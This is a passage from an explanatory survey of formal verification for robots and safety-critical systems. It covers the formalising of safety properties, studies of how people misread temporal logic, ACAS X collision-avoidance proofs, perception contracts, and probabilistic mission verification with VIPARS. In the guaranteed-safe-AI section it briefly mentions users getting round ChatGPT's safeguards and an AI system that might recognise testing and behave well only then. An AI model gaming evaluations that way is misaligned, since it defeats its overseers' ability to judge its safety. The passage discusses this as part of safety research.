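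Vassev considers a property formalisable if engineers can measure it, quantify it or describe it as a function. Injury is hard to formalise because the car cannot measure it, and it may not show until the next day. The word also doesn't specify a cause. A pedestrian might walk into a parked car, or a second car might hit them while swerving to avoid the first. The designer therefore needs conditions on things the car can detect. The first three conditions in the table are Vassev's, and the fourth adapts the braking proof from the first section.

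| Condition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Drive at 20 miles per hour or less near a school or children | Adults elsewhere, and anyone who steps out too close for the car to stop |
| Switch off the engine if the brakes fail near pedestrians | The car may keep rolling |
| In snow, ice or poor visibility, drive slowly with lights and wipers on | Ice that the sensors miss, and how slow is slow enough |
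| Always be able to stop within the clear distance ahead | People hidden behind parked cars, and people who walk into the side of the car |

A car can obey the speed limit and still injure a child. At 20 miles per hour it travels about 9 metres a second. If it takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 10 metres to stop. If a child steps out 5 metres ahead, the car is still doing about 19 miles per hour when it hits them.

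The designer could extend the fourth condition to hidden people by assuming that someone might step out from any gap between parked cars. If the nearest gap is 3 metres ahead, the same car would have to slow to about 9 miles per hour. Driving like that along every street with parked cars would make journeys much longer. The company or a regulator has to decide how much delay to accept before anyone can write the formula.

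The choice of variables also matters. Suppose the designer writes □(child_detected → speed ≤ 20). If the camera misses a child, "child_detected" is false and the formula holds at any speed. Writing "child_near" instead comes closer to the intended meaning, but a proof then needs an assumption about how reliably the camera detects children.

Vassev also lists liveness properties as hard to formalise. This seems wrong as a general claim, since the liveness property "◇ arrived" is very short. He is more convincing about goals that a system can meet by degrees, and about ethics and feelings, which do not correspond to any obvious state of the car.

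### How well people read specifications

Once someone has written a formula, other people need to be able to tell whether it is the right one. Researchers often say that formal specifications are easy to interpret, but they have seldom tested this. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims about temporal logic. None had tested the claims on people other than the paper's own authors.

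Two researchers at Brown University became curious about the question at a talk on robot planning, where neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience noticed a mistake in the speaker's introduction to linear temporal logic. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) then tested how well students on a logic course and researchers who had seen the logic before could translate formulas into English and English into formulas. A first round with 90 students supplied the questions, and three more rounds produced these error rates.

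| Participants | Wrong when reading a formula | Wrong when writing a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out an "always", as in the battery example. About half of the 57 students, and 9 of the 11 who reasoned aloud, misread "x until y" as allowing y never to happen. Someone who misreads it this way would think the permission formula in the table above holds even if permission never comes. The researchers did better than the students but got more than a quarter of their formulas wrong. The students could check only the grammar of their formulas, and Greenman and colleagues acknowledge that a tool for checking the meaning might have reduced the errors.

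Siu and colleagues set a harder task, closer to what someone approving a robot would have to do. They showed 62 participants, most without training in formal methods, a small grid on which a blue team was playing capture the flag, and an STL specification of how the team could move. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, some plan could satisfy it and still lose, or no plan could satisfy it. Each participant judged 30 cases and got 45 per cent right on average, where guessing would give about 33 per cent.

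Participants were right more often than not when the specification was valid, but when it allowed the blue team to lose, they made the dangerous mistake of accepting it more often than they caught the problem. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. Putting the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English.

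Familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with score (0.28). But the 13 participants who knew the field well were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. A project that relies on an expert to approve a specification should therefore put little weight on how sure the expert feels.

A follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested whether working through examples helps. Its 55 participants played a similar game, this time with only two possible answers. Before answering, two groups had to draw three winning paths that satisfied the specification if they thought it valid, or one losing path if they thought it invalid. One of these groups also had software that rejected any path that broke the specification. A control group answered without having to draw paths.

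The control group scored 62 per cent, the group that drew paths without feedback 66 per cent, and the group that drew them with feedback 67 per cent. These differences were not statistically significant. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time people took, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40. Guessing alone would now give 50 per cent, so the higher overall average, 65 per cent compared with 45 per cent in the earlier study, may not mean that people did better.

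The paths help explain why the exercise had so little effect. When a specification was invalid, people who gave a wrong answer were more likely to have drawn paths that satisfied it. They understood the rules well enough to find winning paths, but three winning paths do not rule out a losing one. One participant instead imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. That is a better strategy, because a single losing path proves that the specification is invalid.

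Specifications may still be useful to readers despite these results. In a user study in *Viverra* (2026), people answered questions about computer programs more accurately when they could see verified annotations. Each question concerned a fact stated in one annotation, which is easier than working out everything that a set of rules permits. The capture-the-flag participants were also new to the task, and a model checker could have found the losing paths for them, but only because the researchers had already defined winning precisely. A hospital or a car company has the harder problem of checking whether its definition matches what it wants.

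### Testing the specification itself

Neither a model checker nor a proof checker can solve that problem, because neither has the designer's intention as an input to compare with the formula. If the designer leaves the "always" out of the battery formula, a model checker will correctly confirm that a robot starting with a full battery satisfies it, and a proof checker will accept a valid proof of the same claim.

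Counterexamples can reveal some of these mistakes. Donaldson (2026) points out that a counterexample may indicate a bug in the program or in the specification. If the designer examines the run it shows and finds nothing wrong, the specification is too strict. But if the specification is too weak, the verifier may find no counterexample and report that the proof has succeeded.

The designer can look for weak specifications by testing them on runs already known to be acceptable or unacceptable. A good specification should accept the acceptable runs and reject the others. One unacceptable run is enough to expose the mistake in the battery formula without "always". In this run, the robot starts with a full battery, the battery later runs low, and the robot never docks, yet the formula accepts the run.

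Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *AuXSpec* that such tests can miss errors. They used AI to write specifications for 3,037 programming exercises, each in two versions. One version describes the correct output in logic, and the other can run on test cases, including some with deliberately wrong outputs. They then tried to prove in the theorem prover Lean that the two versions always agree, and found errors in 31 exercises that had already passed every test.

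Experts also reviewed 300 of the exercises by hand and found errors in 21. An attempt to prove the programs correct exposed one more. In nine of the 300, the two versions of the specification agreed but contained the same misreading of the exercise. A proof that they agree cannot reveal that kind of mistake, so somebody has to compare the specification with the original request.

A designer can also test a specification by trying to verify a whole program that is known to be wrong. If the specification is faithful, verification should fail. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind. Many of the programs did fail, but often for unrelated reasons, so the designer needs to look at why the proof failed. For the corridor robot, the designer could remove the check for people from the program and run the model checker again.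 The program should now violate the safety specification, with a counterexample in which the robot touches someone.

Choosing good test runs is difficult for someone who does not know which mistake to look for. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a program that chooses them. The program keeps a list of formulas that fit the user's answers so far, finds a run that satisfies one formula but not another, and asks the user whether that run is acceptable. Each answer eliminates at least one formula, and the user never has to read any of them.

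One of their examples is a robot that picks up objects and delivers them. Two candidate requirements might be:

1. Every pickup is followed later by a delivery.
2. Every pickup is followed later by a delivery, with no other pickup in between.

The run "pickup, pickup, deliver" satisfies the first requirement and violates the second. If the user rejects this run, the program discards the first requirement. In the example, the program found the intended formula after the user judged 16 runs and gave one hint in plain English. Without the hint, it needed 20 runs. When it compared all the candidates, the program found all 36 target formulas, using ten initial runs and, on average, fewer than seven further questions.

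Roy and Huang used a simulated user who always answered correctly. A real user might be unsure about a run or change their mind, and one wrong answer could eliminate the intended formula. Still, judging whether a robot's behaviour is acceptable requires no knowledge of logic, so people may well be better at it than at reading formulas.

Hurley and colleagues also suggest showing people runs that barely satisfy the specification. STL makes this possible because a program can calculate the margin by which a run satisfies it. If the robot must stay more than 1 metre from people and its closest approach on one run is 1.05 metres, the margin is 5 centimetres. A hospital manager who watches that run may decide that 1 metre is too close. Nobody has yet shown that such examples improve people's judgement, and the paths participants drew for themselves did not improve it.

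Examples also show only what their descriptions include. If the description of a run lists only pickups and deliveries, the user cannot see that the robot took a parcel to the wrong ward, and no formula written in terms of those two events can rule it out.

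## Modelling an environment that is only partly known

To check the formula "□ ¬contact", a model checker needs a model in which contact can happen. The robot's program only reads numbers from sensors and sends numbers to motors, so verifying it also requires a model of its environment.

Lyons and colleagues give the example of RAVON, an outdoor robot that should slow down and stop when its proximity sensors detect something. Another team had verified RAVON's software without an environment model, so they could show only that the software sends the right speed commands. The robot could still fail to slow down because of its brakes or the slope, or hit an obstacle that its sensors missed. Other researchers verify a robot's "beliefs", meaning what its program has recorded about the world. They can show, for example, that the robot never drives forward while it has a person recorded ahead. This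 keeps the model small but doesn't establish how often the records are right.

### How quickly the states multiply

Including the surroundings makes a model much larger. Suppose a robot moves on a floor divided into 100 by 100 squares, can face in 8 directions and has 10 battery levels. Each combination is a separate state, so the number of states is

100 × 100 × 8 × 10 = 800,000

A model checker can still list that many one by one. If the building also has five doors that may be open or shut, the doors have 2⁵, or 32, combinations, and the total rises to 25.6 million. A second robot of the same kind brings another 800,000 states of its own, each of which can occur with any state of the first robot and the doors:

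800,000 × 800,000 × 32 ≈ 2 × 10¹³

Searching all of these states at a million a second would take about eight months. Adding one person who can stand on any square would lengthen the search to about 6,500 years. A model checker visits only the states that the system can reach, so it skips impossible combinations, such as both robots on the same square. But this rarely removes enough states to make listing them one by one practical.

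Engineers therefore merge states. If the model records only which of 20 rooms each robot is in, the version with two robots and five doors shrinks to about 82 million states. However, the model no longer shows where in a room each robot is. If a person and a robot are in the same room, the model has to allow for contact even when they are ten metres apart, so the model checker may report collisions that could not happen.

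Continuous quantities cause the same difficulty, because engineers have to divide them into pieces before a model checker can search them. *Safe Control Under Uncertainty* describes a delivery drone whose state has six dimensions. Dividing each dimension into only 20 intervals would give 64 million regions.

Model checking is still the most common formal method in robotics research. Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, found that 130 of 181 papers used it, while 18 used theorem proving. Besides size, they name a changing environment as an obstacle, because it makes it hard to capture every interaction and uncertainty in the model.

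### How doubtful assumptions limit a proof

Let F mean that a mission fails, and A that all the assumptions behind the proof hold. Every failure happens either while the assumptions hold or while they don't, so

P(F) = P(F and A) + P(F and not A)

The proof does not cover what the robot does when an assumption fails. To be safe, we can count every such mission as a failure, which gives an upper bound:

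P(F) ≤ P(F and A) + P(not A)

Suppose engineers have verified that the robot fails in at most 0.1 per cent of missions when the assumptions hold, and the assumptions fail in 2 per cent of missions. The upper bound on the overall failure rate is then about 2.1 per cent. Proving a failure rate of 0.01 per cent instead lowers this bound only to about 2.0 per cent. Halving the share of missions in which the assumptions fail, with the proven rate still at 0.1 per cent, lowers it to about 1.1 per cent.

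When the environment is uncertain, strengthening a proof achieves little once the verified failure rate is well below the chance that an assumption is false. But the original proof may still have been worthwhile. If the unverified program failed in 5 per cent of missions even when the assumptions held, the bound would be 6.9 per cent, and verifying and correcting the program would cut that bound by about 70 per cent.

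The bound may be too pessimistic, because a robot on an unexpectedly slippery floor may still arrive safely. It may also be too optimistic if the figure of 2 per cent is a guess. To claim that figure with 95 per cent confidence, engineers would need to observe about 150 missions and find that every assumption held in all of them, according to the 3/n rule. They can also check the assumptions separately and add up the limits on their failure rates. If five assumptions each fail in at most 0.4 per cent of missions, then at most 2 per cent of missions involve any failed assumption, whether or not the assumptions tend to fail together.

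### Sets, probabilities and ranges

How often the assumptions fail depends partly on how strong they are. In the corridor example, the robot misses its deadline if the corridor stays occupied through four ten-second steps. The designer can describe the people in the corridor in at least three ways.

| Assumption about the corridor | Guarantee | When it becomes useless |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody occupies it for more than 30 seconds at a stretch (a set of possibilities) | Every crossing is on time | People may stay for any length of time |
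| It clears with probability 50 per cent at each step (a fixed probability) | 94 per cent of crossings are on time | The figure is wrong, or one step depends on another |
| It clears with a probability between 40 and 60 per cent at each step (a range) | At least 87 per cent are on time | The range is so wide that the guaranteed figure is too low to act on |

A worst-case model lists what might happen without assigning probabilities, and the guarantee covers everything on the list. It suits a designer who knows a limit, such as the greatest speed at which people walk, but has no data on how often they reach it. A longer list makes it less likely that something unlisted will happen, but it also forces the robot to be more cautious.

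In MIRI's *André Platzer on Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems*, the computer scientist André Platzer describes a robot controller that his group verified on the assumption that obstacles could move in any direction, up to a maximum speed. When colleagues tried it, they complained that the robot avoided narrow doorways. This behaviour was correct, because something might come round the corner faster than the robot could stop. Industrial partners later confirmed that the controller was not too cautious for the places where they meant to use it. But the same robot might hardly move in a hospital full of narrow doorways.

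Modelling the environment with fixed probabilities allows the robot to be less cautious. Lyons and colleagues, for example, represent uncertain quantities such as the robot's position by probability distributions. But a single wrong figure can invalidate the result, and so can a wrong assumption of independence. Suppose that half the time the person in the corridor is walking through, and half the time a group of doctors has stopped there for ten minutes. Measurements would show that the corridor clears in the first ten seconds 50 per cent of the time, which matches the model. But the robot would be late half the time, whereas the model predicts one time in sixteen.

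The right action may also change with the probabilities. In *Safe Control Under Uncertainty*, the drone can take a short, narrow route between obstacles or a longer one around them. The narrow route is best in light turbulence, but the longer one is safer in strong turbulence, so a plan calculated for calm weather could be dangerous in high wind.

A designer with limited data can give the model a range for a probability instead of a single value. If the corridor cleared in 50 of 100 observed steps that began with it occupied, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the chance of clearing runs from about 40 to 60 per cent. The model checker uses the least favourable value, 40 per cent, at every step, so the probability of arriving on time is at least 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87 per cent. This figure holds even if the chance of clearing changes from step to step, as long as it stays within the range. The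 doctors would still break this assumption, because once they have stopped, the chance of the corridor clearing is close to zero. Extending the range down to zero would include them, but would leave no guarantee of arriving on time.

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues order such models by how much they can express. Transition systems come first, then models that add probabilities, then models that limit what the system can observe, and finally models in which the probabilities are themselves uncertain. They recommend choosing the model that best suits the application rather than the most expressive one.

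### Two aircraft on a collision course

The largest worst-case analysis of this kind concerns ACAS X, a system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to prevent mid-air collisions. It advises pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed, but never to turn. It is designed to keep two aircraft from coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time.

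The designers of ACAS X used probabilities. They estimated how likely aircraft are to climb, descend or turn, and a computer then calculated a table of scores that balances the risk of collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, checked the table against a separate worst-case model, which did not depend on the designers' probabilities. They made these assumptions:

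- ACAS X has exact data on the position and speed of both aircraft.
- The other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed.
- The pilot who receives the advice does not turn, and begins to follow it within a fixed delay, accelerating at a quarter of the strength of gravity or more.
- During the delay, the pilot may accelerate up or down at up to a third of the strength of gravity.

The last assumption makes a large difference. Suppose two aircraft approach head-on in level flight at the same height, and one pilot is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. If the pilot responds at once, the aircraft is 100 feet higher after about 5.6 seconds. If the pilot takes three seconds to respond and meanwhile begins to descend as sharply as the model allows, reaching that height takes about 17 seconds. The advice is provably safe only if the other aircraft needs at least that long to come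 within 500 feet horizontally.

Jeannin and colleagues turned this reasoning into a formula for the safe region of each advisory, the positions and speeds from which following it cannot lead to a near-collision. They proved the formula correct in KeYmaera. They could then check an advisory with simple arithmetic on the current positions and speeds instead of tracing infinitely many future paths, which made it possible to check all 648,591,384,375 combinations of conditions in the table.

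With a three-second delay, about 15 billion combinations (2.3 per cent) were counterexamples, in which the table's advice was not provably safe but some other advice was. The remaining 97.7 per cent includes situations in which no advice was provably safe, so it is not a safety rate.

In one counterexample, two aircraft were about to cross altitudes safely. The table's advisory was for the climbing pilot to stop climbing, which would have led to a near-collision about 20 seconds later. A major cause was the table's inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing, which the developers set about improving. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, report that the ACAS X team had independently found a very similar case through simulation.

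Many of the 15 billion counterexamples were false alarms. The first analysis assumed that the pilot would follow the same advice for ever, whereas ACAS X can change its advice every second. When Jeannin and colleagues allowed for one later correction, the number fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. In one of the remaining cases, the pilot is descending at 2,000 feet per minute while an aircraft 300 feet above descends faster. The table advises the pilot to keep descending. Even the strongest later advice, to descend at 2,500 feet per minute, would not separate the aircraft enough. Climbing from the start would have been safe.

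When a situation falls between entries in the table, ACAS X blends the scores of the nearest ones. The check did not include these blended scores, so Jeannin and colleagues call it "a (thorough) test" of the table rather than a verification.

Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, dropped the assumption that the other aircraft flies straight. They modelled the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently, and proved that from certain starting positions the first pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision. They still had to limit how sharply the other aircraft can climb or dive, since a pilot cannot be sure of escaping a more agile aircraft. The result is also weaker in one respect than the earlier proofs, which covered every way of obeying the advice, because it shows only that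 a safe way exists.

### Cameras and neural networks

The ACAS X proofs start from exact positions and speeds. A car or drone with a camera has to estimate them from images, usually with a neural network, a program trained on examples. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) explains why this makes modelling harder. A network can have billions of parameters, and nobody knows how to define a pedestrian or a lane marking in terms of pixels. The images also depend on the light, the weather and the camera in ways that are difficult to describe. Even with only one megapixel and 256 shades of grey, there are 256 to the power of a million possible images, so no search can check them all.

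Some researchers represent the camera and neural network as a table of measured errors. They run the network on images for which they know the right answer and count how often it mistakes one position for another. They use these frequencies as probabilities in a model of the whole system, which a model checker can analyse. One team did this for an aeroplane following the centre line of a taxiway, and added confidence intervals because the number of images was limited.

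Mitra and colleagues note that many methods treat each image separately, which can make the result much too optimistic. Suppose the aeroplane leaves the taxiway after three wrong estimates in a row, and 5 per cent of estimates are wrong. If the errors are independent, any given three consecutive estimates are all wrong about once in 8,000 times. But if the errors come from glare that lasts for several images, all three could be wrong as often as once in 20 times.

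Another method uses a perception contract, which limits how far the network's estimate may be from the true value. Engineers prove that the rest of the system is safe as long as the error stays within that limit. In the braking example, the robot needed 0.65 metres of room before it could accelerate. If its distance estimate may be wrong by up to 0.2 metres, the program can require an estimate of at least 0.85 metres, and the original proof still holds.

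Nobody can prove that the network satisfies such a contract, because the contract refers to the true distance, which has no formal definition in terms of the image. Engineers have to compare the network's estimates with measured distances instead. For automated landing, one team used contracts to find the lighting conditions and sun angles in which the system was safe. Such a search starts with a wide range of conditions and narrows it until the proof succeeds and the contract fits the data.

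Researchers have also modelled the camera directly, using the geometry of a pinhole camera to calculate which image it would take from each position in an artificial scene. The guarantee then covers every position in the scene, but analysing scenes with 800 edges took about an hour, and a real street is far more complicated. Others train a second network to generate images that a camera might plausibly take, and verify the system for all of them. That guarantee does not cover images that the second network cannot generate.

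These methods can therefore guarantee that a system is safe, or safe with a stated probability, if its perception errors resemble those in the data. The guarantee may be modest, such as one method's guarantee of 75 per cent safety for a simulated racing car with noisy laser measurements. Mitra and colleagues conclude that guarantees based on a fixed set of data are valid only within a narrow range of operating conditions, which a runtime monitor may be able to recognise. Most of the labelled data comes from simulation, because collecting it in the real world is expensive. Engineers also retrain the networks, and carrying a proof over from one version to the next is still an open problem.

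### Bugs around verified software

Software that controls nothing physical also has an environment, made up of the operating system, the network and other programs. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that spread work or data over several computers and come with machine-checked proofs. By reading and testing the code, they found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or give users wrong results.

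The study found that the bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools, and the thin layer of unverified code that connects each system to its surroundings. Faria (2017) quotes this finding in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers. The proofs covered the protocols, which are the rules by which the computers coordinate, and in more than eight months the researchers found no bugs there. They did find protocol bugs in the records of unverified systems.

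MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of course notes, explains how verified systems can still have bugs. For example, the proof may assume that the operating system sends messages correctly when it doesn't. The specification may also leave open whether the system can carry out the same request twice, so a program that does so still satisfies it.

The study is good evidence that proofs remove bugs from the code they cover, but weaker evidence that verification is worth the resources it takes. Jones (2017), replying to Faria, argues that verification should be compared with other techniques given the same resources. A team that spent as much on testing as others spend on proofs might also produce very reliable software, and comparing verified systems with ordinary unverified ones does not rule that out.

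Proving a design correct without verifying the code leaves an even larger gap. The software-testing company Antithesis tested programs based on Raft, a formally specified protocol for keeping copies of data consistent. Its *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* reports bugs found with a simple test that a junior engineer could write in less than a day. The specification covers the core of the protocol but omits practical details such as replacing a failed computer or handling corrupted messages. Antithesis sells testing, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but a proof about the core could not have ruled out faults in those details.

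### Whether a proof can be about a machine

Brian Cantwell Smith had raised a more general objection decades earlier. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), he argued that a proof of correctness compares a program with a specification, and that both rest on a model that leaves out most of the world. He recalled that in 1960 an American early-warning radar in Greenland signalled a Soviet missile attack when it had detected the rising moon. A proof that the software matched its specification would not have prevented the false alarm if the specification took no account of the moon.

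James Fetzer took the argument further in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that mathematical proof applies to abstract objects such as algorithms, while a running program is a physical process in a machine, and people can learn how a machine behaves only by observing it. He concluded that no proof can guarantee what a real computer will do.

Smith and Fetzer are right about this, and people who do verification often agree. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues write that provable guarantees concern the model, not the actual system. The usual reply is that a proof still narrows down where an error could be. Platzer told MIRI that verification ultimately reduces the correctness of a system to the question of whether the model is right. A collision could come from a mistake in the reasoning or from a false assumption about the world, and a proof lets engineers concentrate on checking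 the assumptions.

This reply works best if the assumptions are explicit, and attempting a proof helps to expose them. When Platzer's group changed their model to let obstacles move, the proof failed until they added a limit on the obstacles' speed. Programmers working without a proof had missed a related problem. Their robot treated walls as fixed, which seems reasonable, but it kept colliding with obstacles that came from behind corners.

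However, a proof only requires assumptions about things that the model includes. If a model of missiles omits the moon, the proof will succeed without any assumption about the moon. Platzer recommends checking whether a model has the ordinary properties that everyone expects of the real system. This can reveal errors in what the model includes, but it is less likely to reveal what the model has left out.

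### A model of the world

The dispute is at its widest over the proposal to verify powerful AI systems in the same way. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that such systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees. Dalrymple was then at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds work on the idea. The proposal has three parts:

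1. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world.
2. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that others can check.

The world model should include both uncertainty that people can express as probabilities and uncertainty that they can't, so it may combine all the kinds of model described above. It should cover every future effect that matters to the safety specification and, where feasible, overestimate the range of possible outcomes.

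Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give enough confidence in very capable systems. Testers may miss a dangerous input that a determined attacker later finds. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well only then. To show the value of theory, they point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, whereas fewer than 0.4 per cent do so now that engineers understand structures better. The comparison supports the use of models, but a model of an AI system's environment may also have to predict how people will respond to the system's output, and bridge engineers face no similar problem.

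Critics object that nobody has an adequate model of the world or is likely to have one soon. For example, proving that a machine for making DNA will never produce anything harmful would require a model that predicts what any DNA sequence could do in a human body. Building that model would take detailed data about the body as well as the laws of chemistry. Someone would also have to show that the machine in the laboratory matches the one in the proof. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that a proposal of this kind would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

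One reply is that an incomplete model can still be useful. To prove that a robot stops in time, designers can assume a maximum walking speed instead of predicting where people will walk. Similarly, the DNA machine could refuse every sequence not on an approved list. Proving that it follows the list requires a model of the machine but not of human biology.

This reply is sound, but the machine would reject many harmless and useful sequences, much as Platzer's robot would not go through narrow doorways. The proof would show only that the machine makes nothing outside the list, and biologists would still have to judge whether everything on the list is safe. It is hard to see what the approved list would contain for an AI system that talks to millions of people.

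The two sides disagree less about smaller projects. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write formally verified software, but does not consider it a substitute for other safety work. He also thinks that verified tools could not compete with generally capable AI if developers had to choose between them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among its research aims but acknowledges that they "remain challenging to construct".

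Deliberate attacks make the problem worse. The assumption in the earlier example failed in 2 per cent of ordinary missions, but an attacker who knows what the model leaves out can try to make it fail every time. If the attacker succeeds, the bound on failures offers no protection. Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees partly because of attackers, but a guarantee protects only against attacks that the world model includes.

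Testing depends on assumptions about the world too. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has driven a million miles safely. If other drivers become used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, the record no longer shows how safe the car is. A proof based on the drivers' old habits would also be out of date, but the engineers would have had to state their assumptions about other drivers to complete it.

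## Computing a guarantee and testing it on a real robot

Once engineers have a criterion and an environment model, they can calculate how well a system should perform and compare the result with a real robot's performance. The research groups of Damian Lyons at Fordham University and Ronald Arkin at the Georgia Institute of Technology have done both for missions like the basement search described earlier. Their robot was a four-wheeled Pioneer 3-AT, which turns by skidding, like a tank. It counts wheel rotations to estimate how far it has gone, a method called dead reckoning. Because the wheels slip, the estimate gets worse as the robot drives.

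### Turning a mission into two loops

The designer starts in MissionLab, a toolkit for programming robots by drawing diagrams. Circles stand for behaviours, such as "go to this point" or "spin". Boxes between the circles stand for triggers, such as "at goal" or "has turned", which switch the robot from one behaviour to the next. To search a room, the robot needs only three behaviours. It wanders until its camera detects the target, moves towards the target, and stops once it is near.

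Model checking such a small diagram would be fast but almost useless, because a single circle may cover many sensor readings and motor commands. The diagram shows that the robot heads for the door before the room, but not whether it gets through the door.

The next step is therefore to translate the diagram into a more detailed notation called PARS (Process Algebra for Robot Schemas). A process algebra describes programs that run side by side and exchange messages. PARS combines two processes, P and Q, in three ways:

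| Notation | Meaning | Total time if P waits 10 seconds and Q waits 30 |
|---|---|---|
| P ; Q | Q starts when P finishes | 40 seconds |
| P \| Q | Both run until both have finished | 30 seconds |
| P # Q | Both run until either has finished | 10 seconds |

In PARS, "go to this point" is written as a loop. The program reads the robot's position and stops if the robot is close enough to the goal. Otherwise, it sends the motors a speed that depends on the remaining distance and repeats the loop.

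The model of the robot is also a loop. In each time step, it outputs the robot's position with some sensor error. It then takes in the commanded speed and heading, adds a random error to each and calculates the new position. Arkin and colleagues propose that experts build a library of such models for different robots, sensors and surroundings, so that mission designers only have to choose from a list.

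### One step of the arithmetic

VIPARS (Verification in PARS), the part of MissionLab that does the calculation, connects the two loops so that speed commands flow from the program to the robot model and position reports flow back. It matches each message sent with a message received to find a single larger loop that contains both. For example, if the robot model sends two reports per round and the program reads only one, the larger loop contains one round of the model and two of the program. If the messages cannot be matched this way, there is no larger loop and the method does not apply.

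VIPARS then traces each variable through the messages to get a formula, called a flow function, that gives its value after one round. Lyons, Arkin and colleagues, in *Verifying Performance for Autonomous Robot Missions with Uncertainty*, give an example for a robot approaching a goal. In one dimension, let r be the robot's true position, g the goal, e the error in the position report, w the error in the speed, and Δt the length of a step. If the program commands a speed of k times the distance that seems to remain, then

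new r = r + (k(g − r − e) + w)Δt

Repeating this formula with particular numbers for the errors e and w simulates one possible journey. VIPARS uses probability distributions instead, so one pass covers all possible journeys. The basic distribution is the normal distribution, or bell curve, which has a mean and a variance (the square of the standard deviation). When two independent quantities each follow a bell curve, their sum does too. Its mean is the sum of the two means, and its variance is the sum of the two variances.

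A simpler program might command a steady 1 metre per second for ten seconds, to reach a point 10 metres away. Suppose the starting position has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and the speed error in each second has a standard deviation of 0.05 metres per second. Each second then adds 1 metre to the position's mean and 0.05², or 0.0025, to its variance.

| Time | Mean position | Variance | Standard deviation |
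|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 m | 0.0100 | 0.10 m |
| 1 second | 1 m | 0.0125 | 0.11 m |
| 2 seconds | 2 m | 0.0150 | 0.12 m |
| 10 seconds | 10 m | 0.0350 | 0.19 m |

In the last row, the robot has a probability of about 82 per cent of being within 25 centimetres of its destination, which just meets an 80 per cent threshold. If the speed error were twice as large, the probability would be 55 per cent. The research team tried VIPARS on similar variations. Neither a program that aimed slightly to one side of the goal nor a correct program on a noisier robot ever reached the 80 per cent threshold.

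Adding the variances is correct only if the error in one second is unrelated to the error in the next. A worn tyre, for example, might make the robot slightly slow for the whole journey. If the speed error stays the same for all ten seconds, the final standard deviation is about 0.51 metres, and the probability of stopping within 25 centimetres falls to 38 per cent.

A real mission has many more variables. VIPARS arranges them in a dynamic Bayesian network, which records which variables at one step affect which at the next. It uses the network to repeat the calculation, adding up the probability that the robot has met the criterion. If the total passes the designer's threshold before the deadline, VIPARS reports success. It also returns the full distribution of positions.

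### What happens at a wall

When a robot may hit an obstacle, a single bell curve wide enough to cover both passing it and getting stuck would hide the fact that these are separate outcomes. Lyons and colleagues therefore use a weighted mixture of bell curves. Suppose the robot drives past a corner 30 centimetres to the right of its path, and its sideways position has a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. About 7 per cent of the bell curve lies beyond the corner, so the robot has about a 7 per cent chance of hitting it. The mixture then has one curve with a weight of 0.93 that continues towards the goal, and another with a weight of 0.07 that stays at the corner.

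VIPARS uses bell curves to avoid listing states. On a flat floor, each curve takes six numbers: two for its centre, three for its spread and one for its weight. Ten curves take 60 numbers whatever the size of the room, whereas a grid needs more squares for a bigger room. Extracting the formulas also takes little computation. In the worst case, the work grows with the number of variables times the number of processes and messages, while the number of states in a model checker multiplies with each added variable. Lyons and colleagues report that many of their calculations take less than a few minutes.

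But the explosion partly returns, because each curve may split again at the next obstacle, so the number of curves can grow exponentially with the number of steps. VIPARS limits the number by discarding the curves with the smallest weights and scaling up the remaining weights to total 100 per cent. This has little effect on estimates of the most likely outcomes, but it can remove rare ones entirely. If a discarded curve represented a 1-in-500 chance of falling down a staircase, the calculated chance of that fall would be zero.

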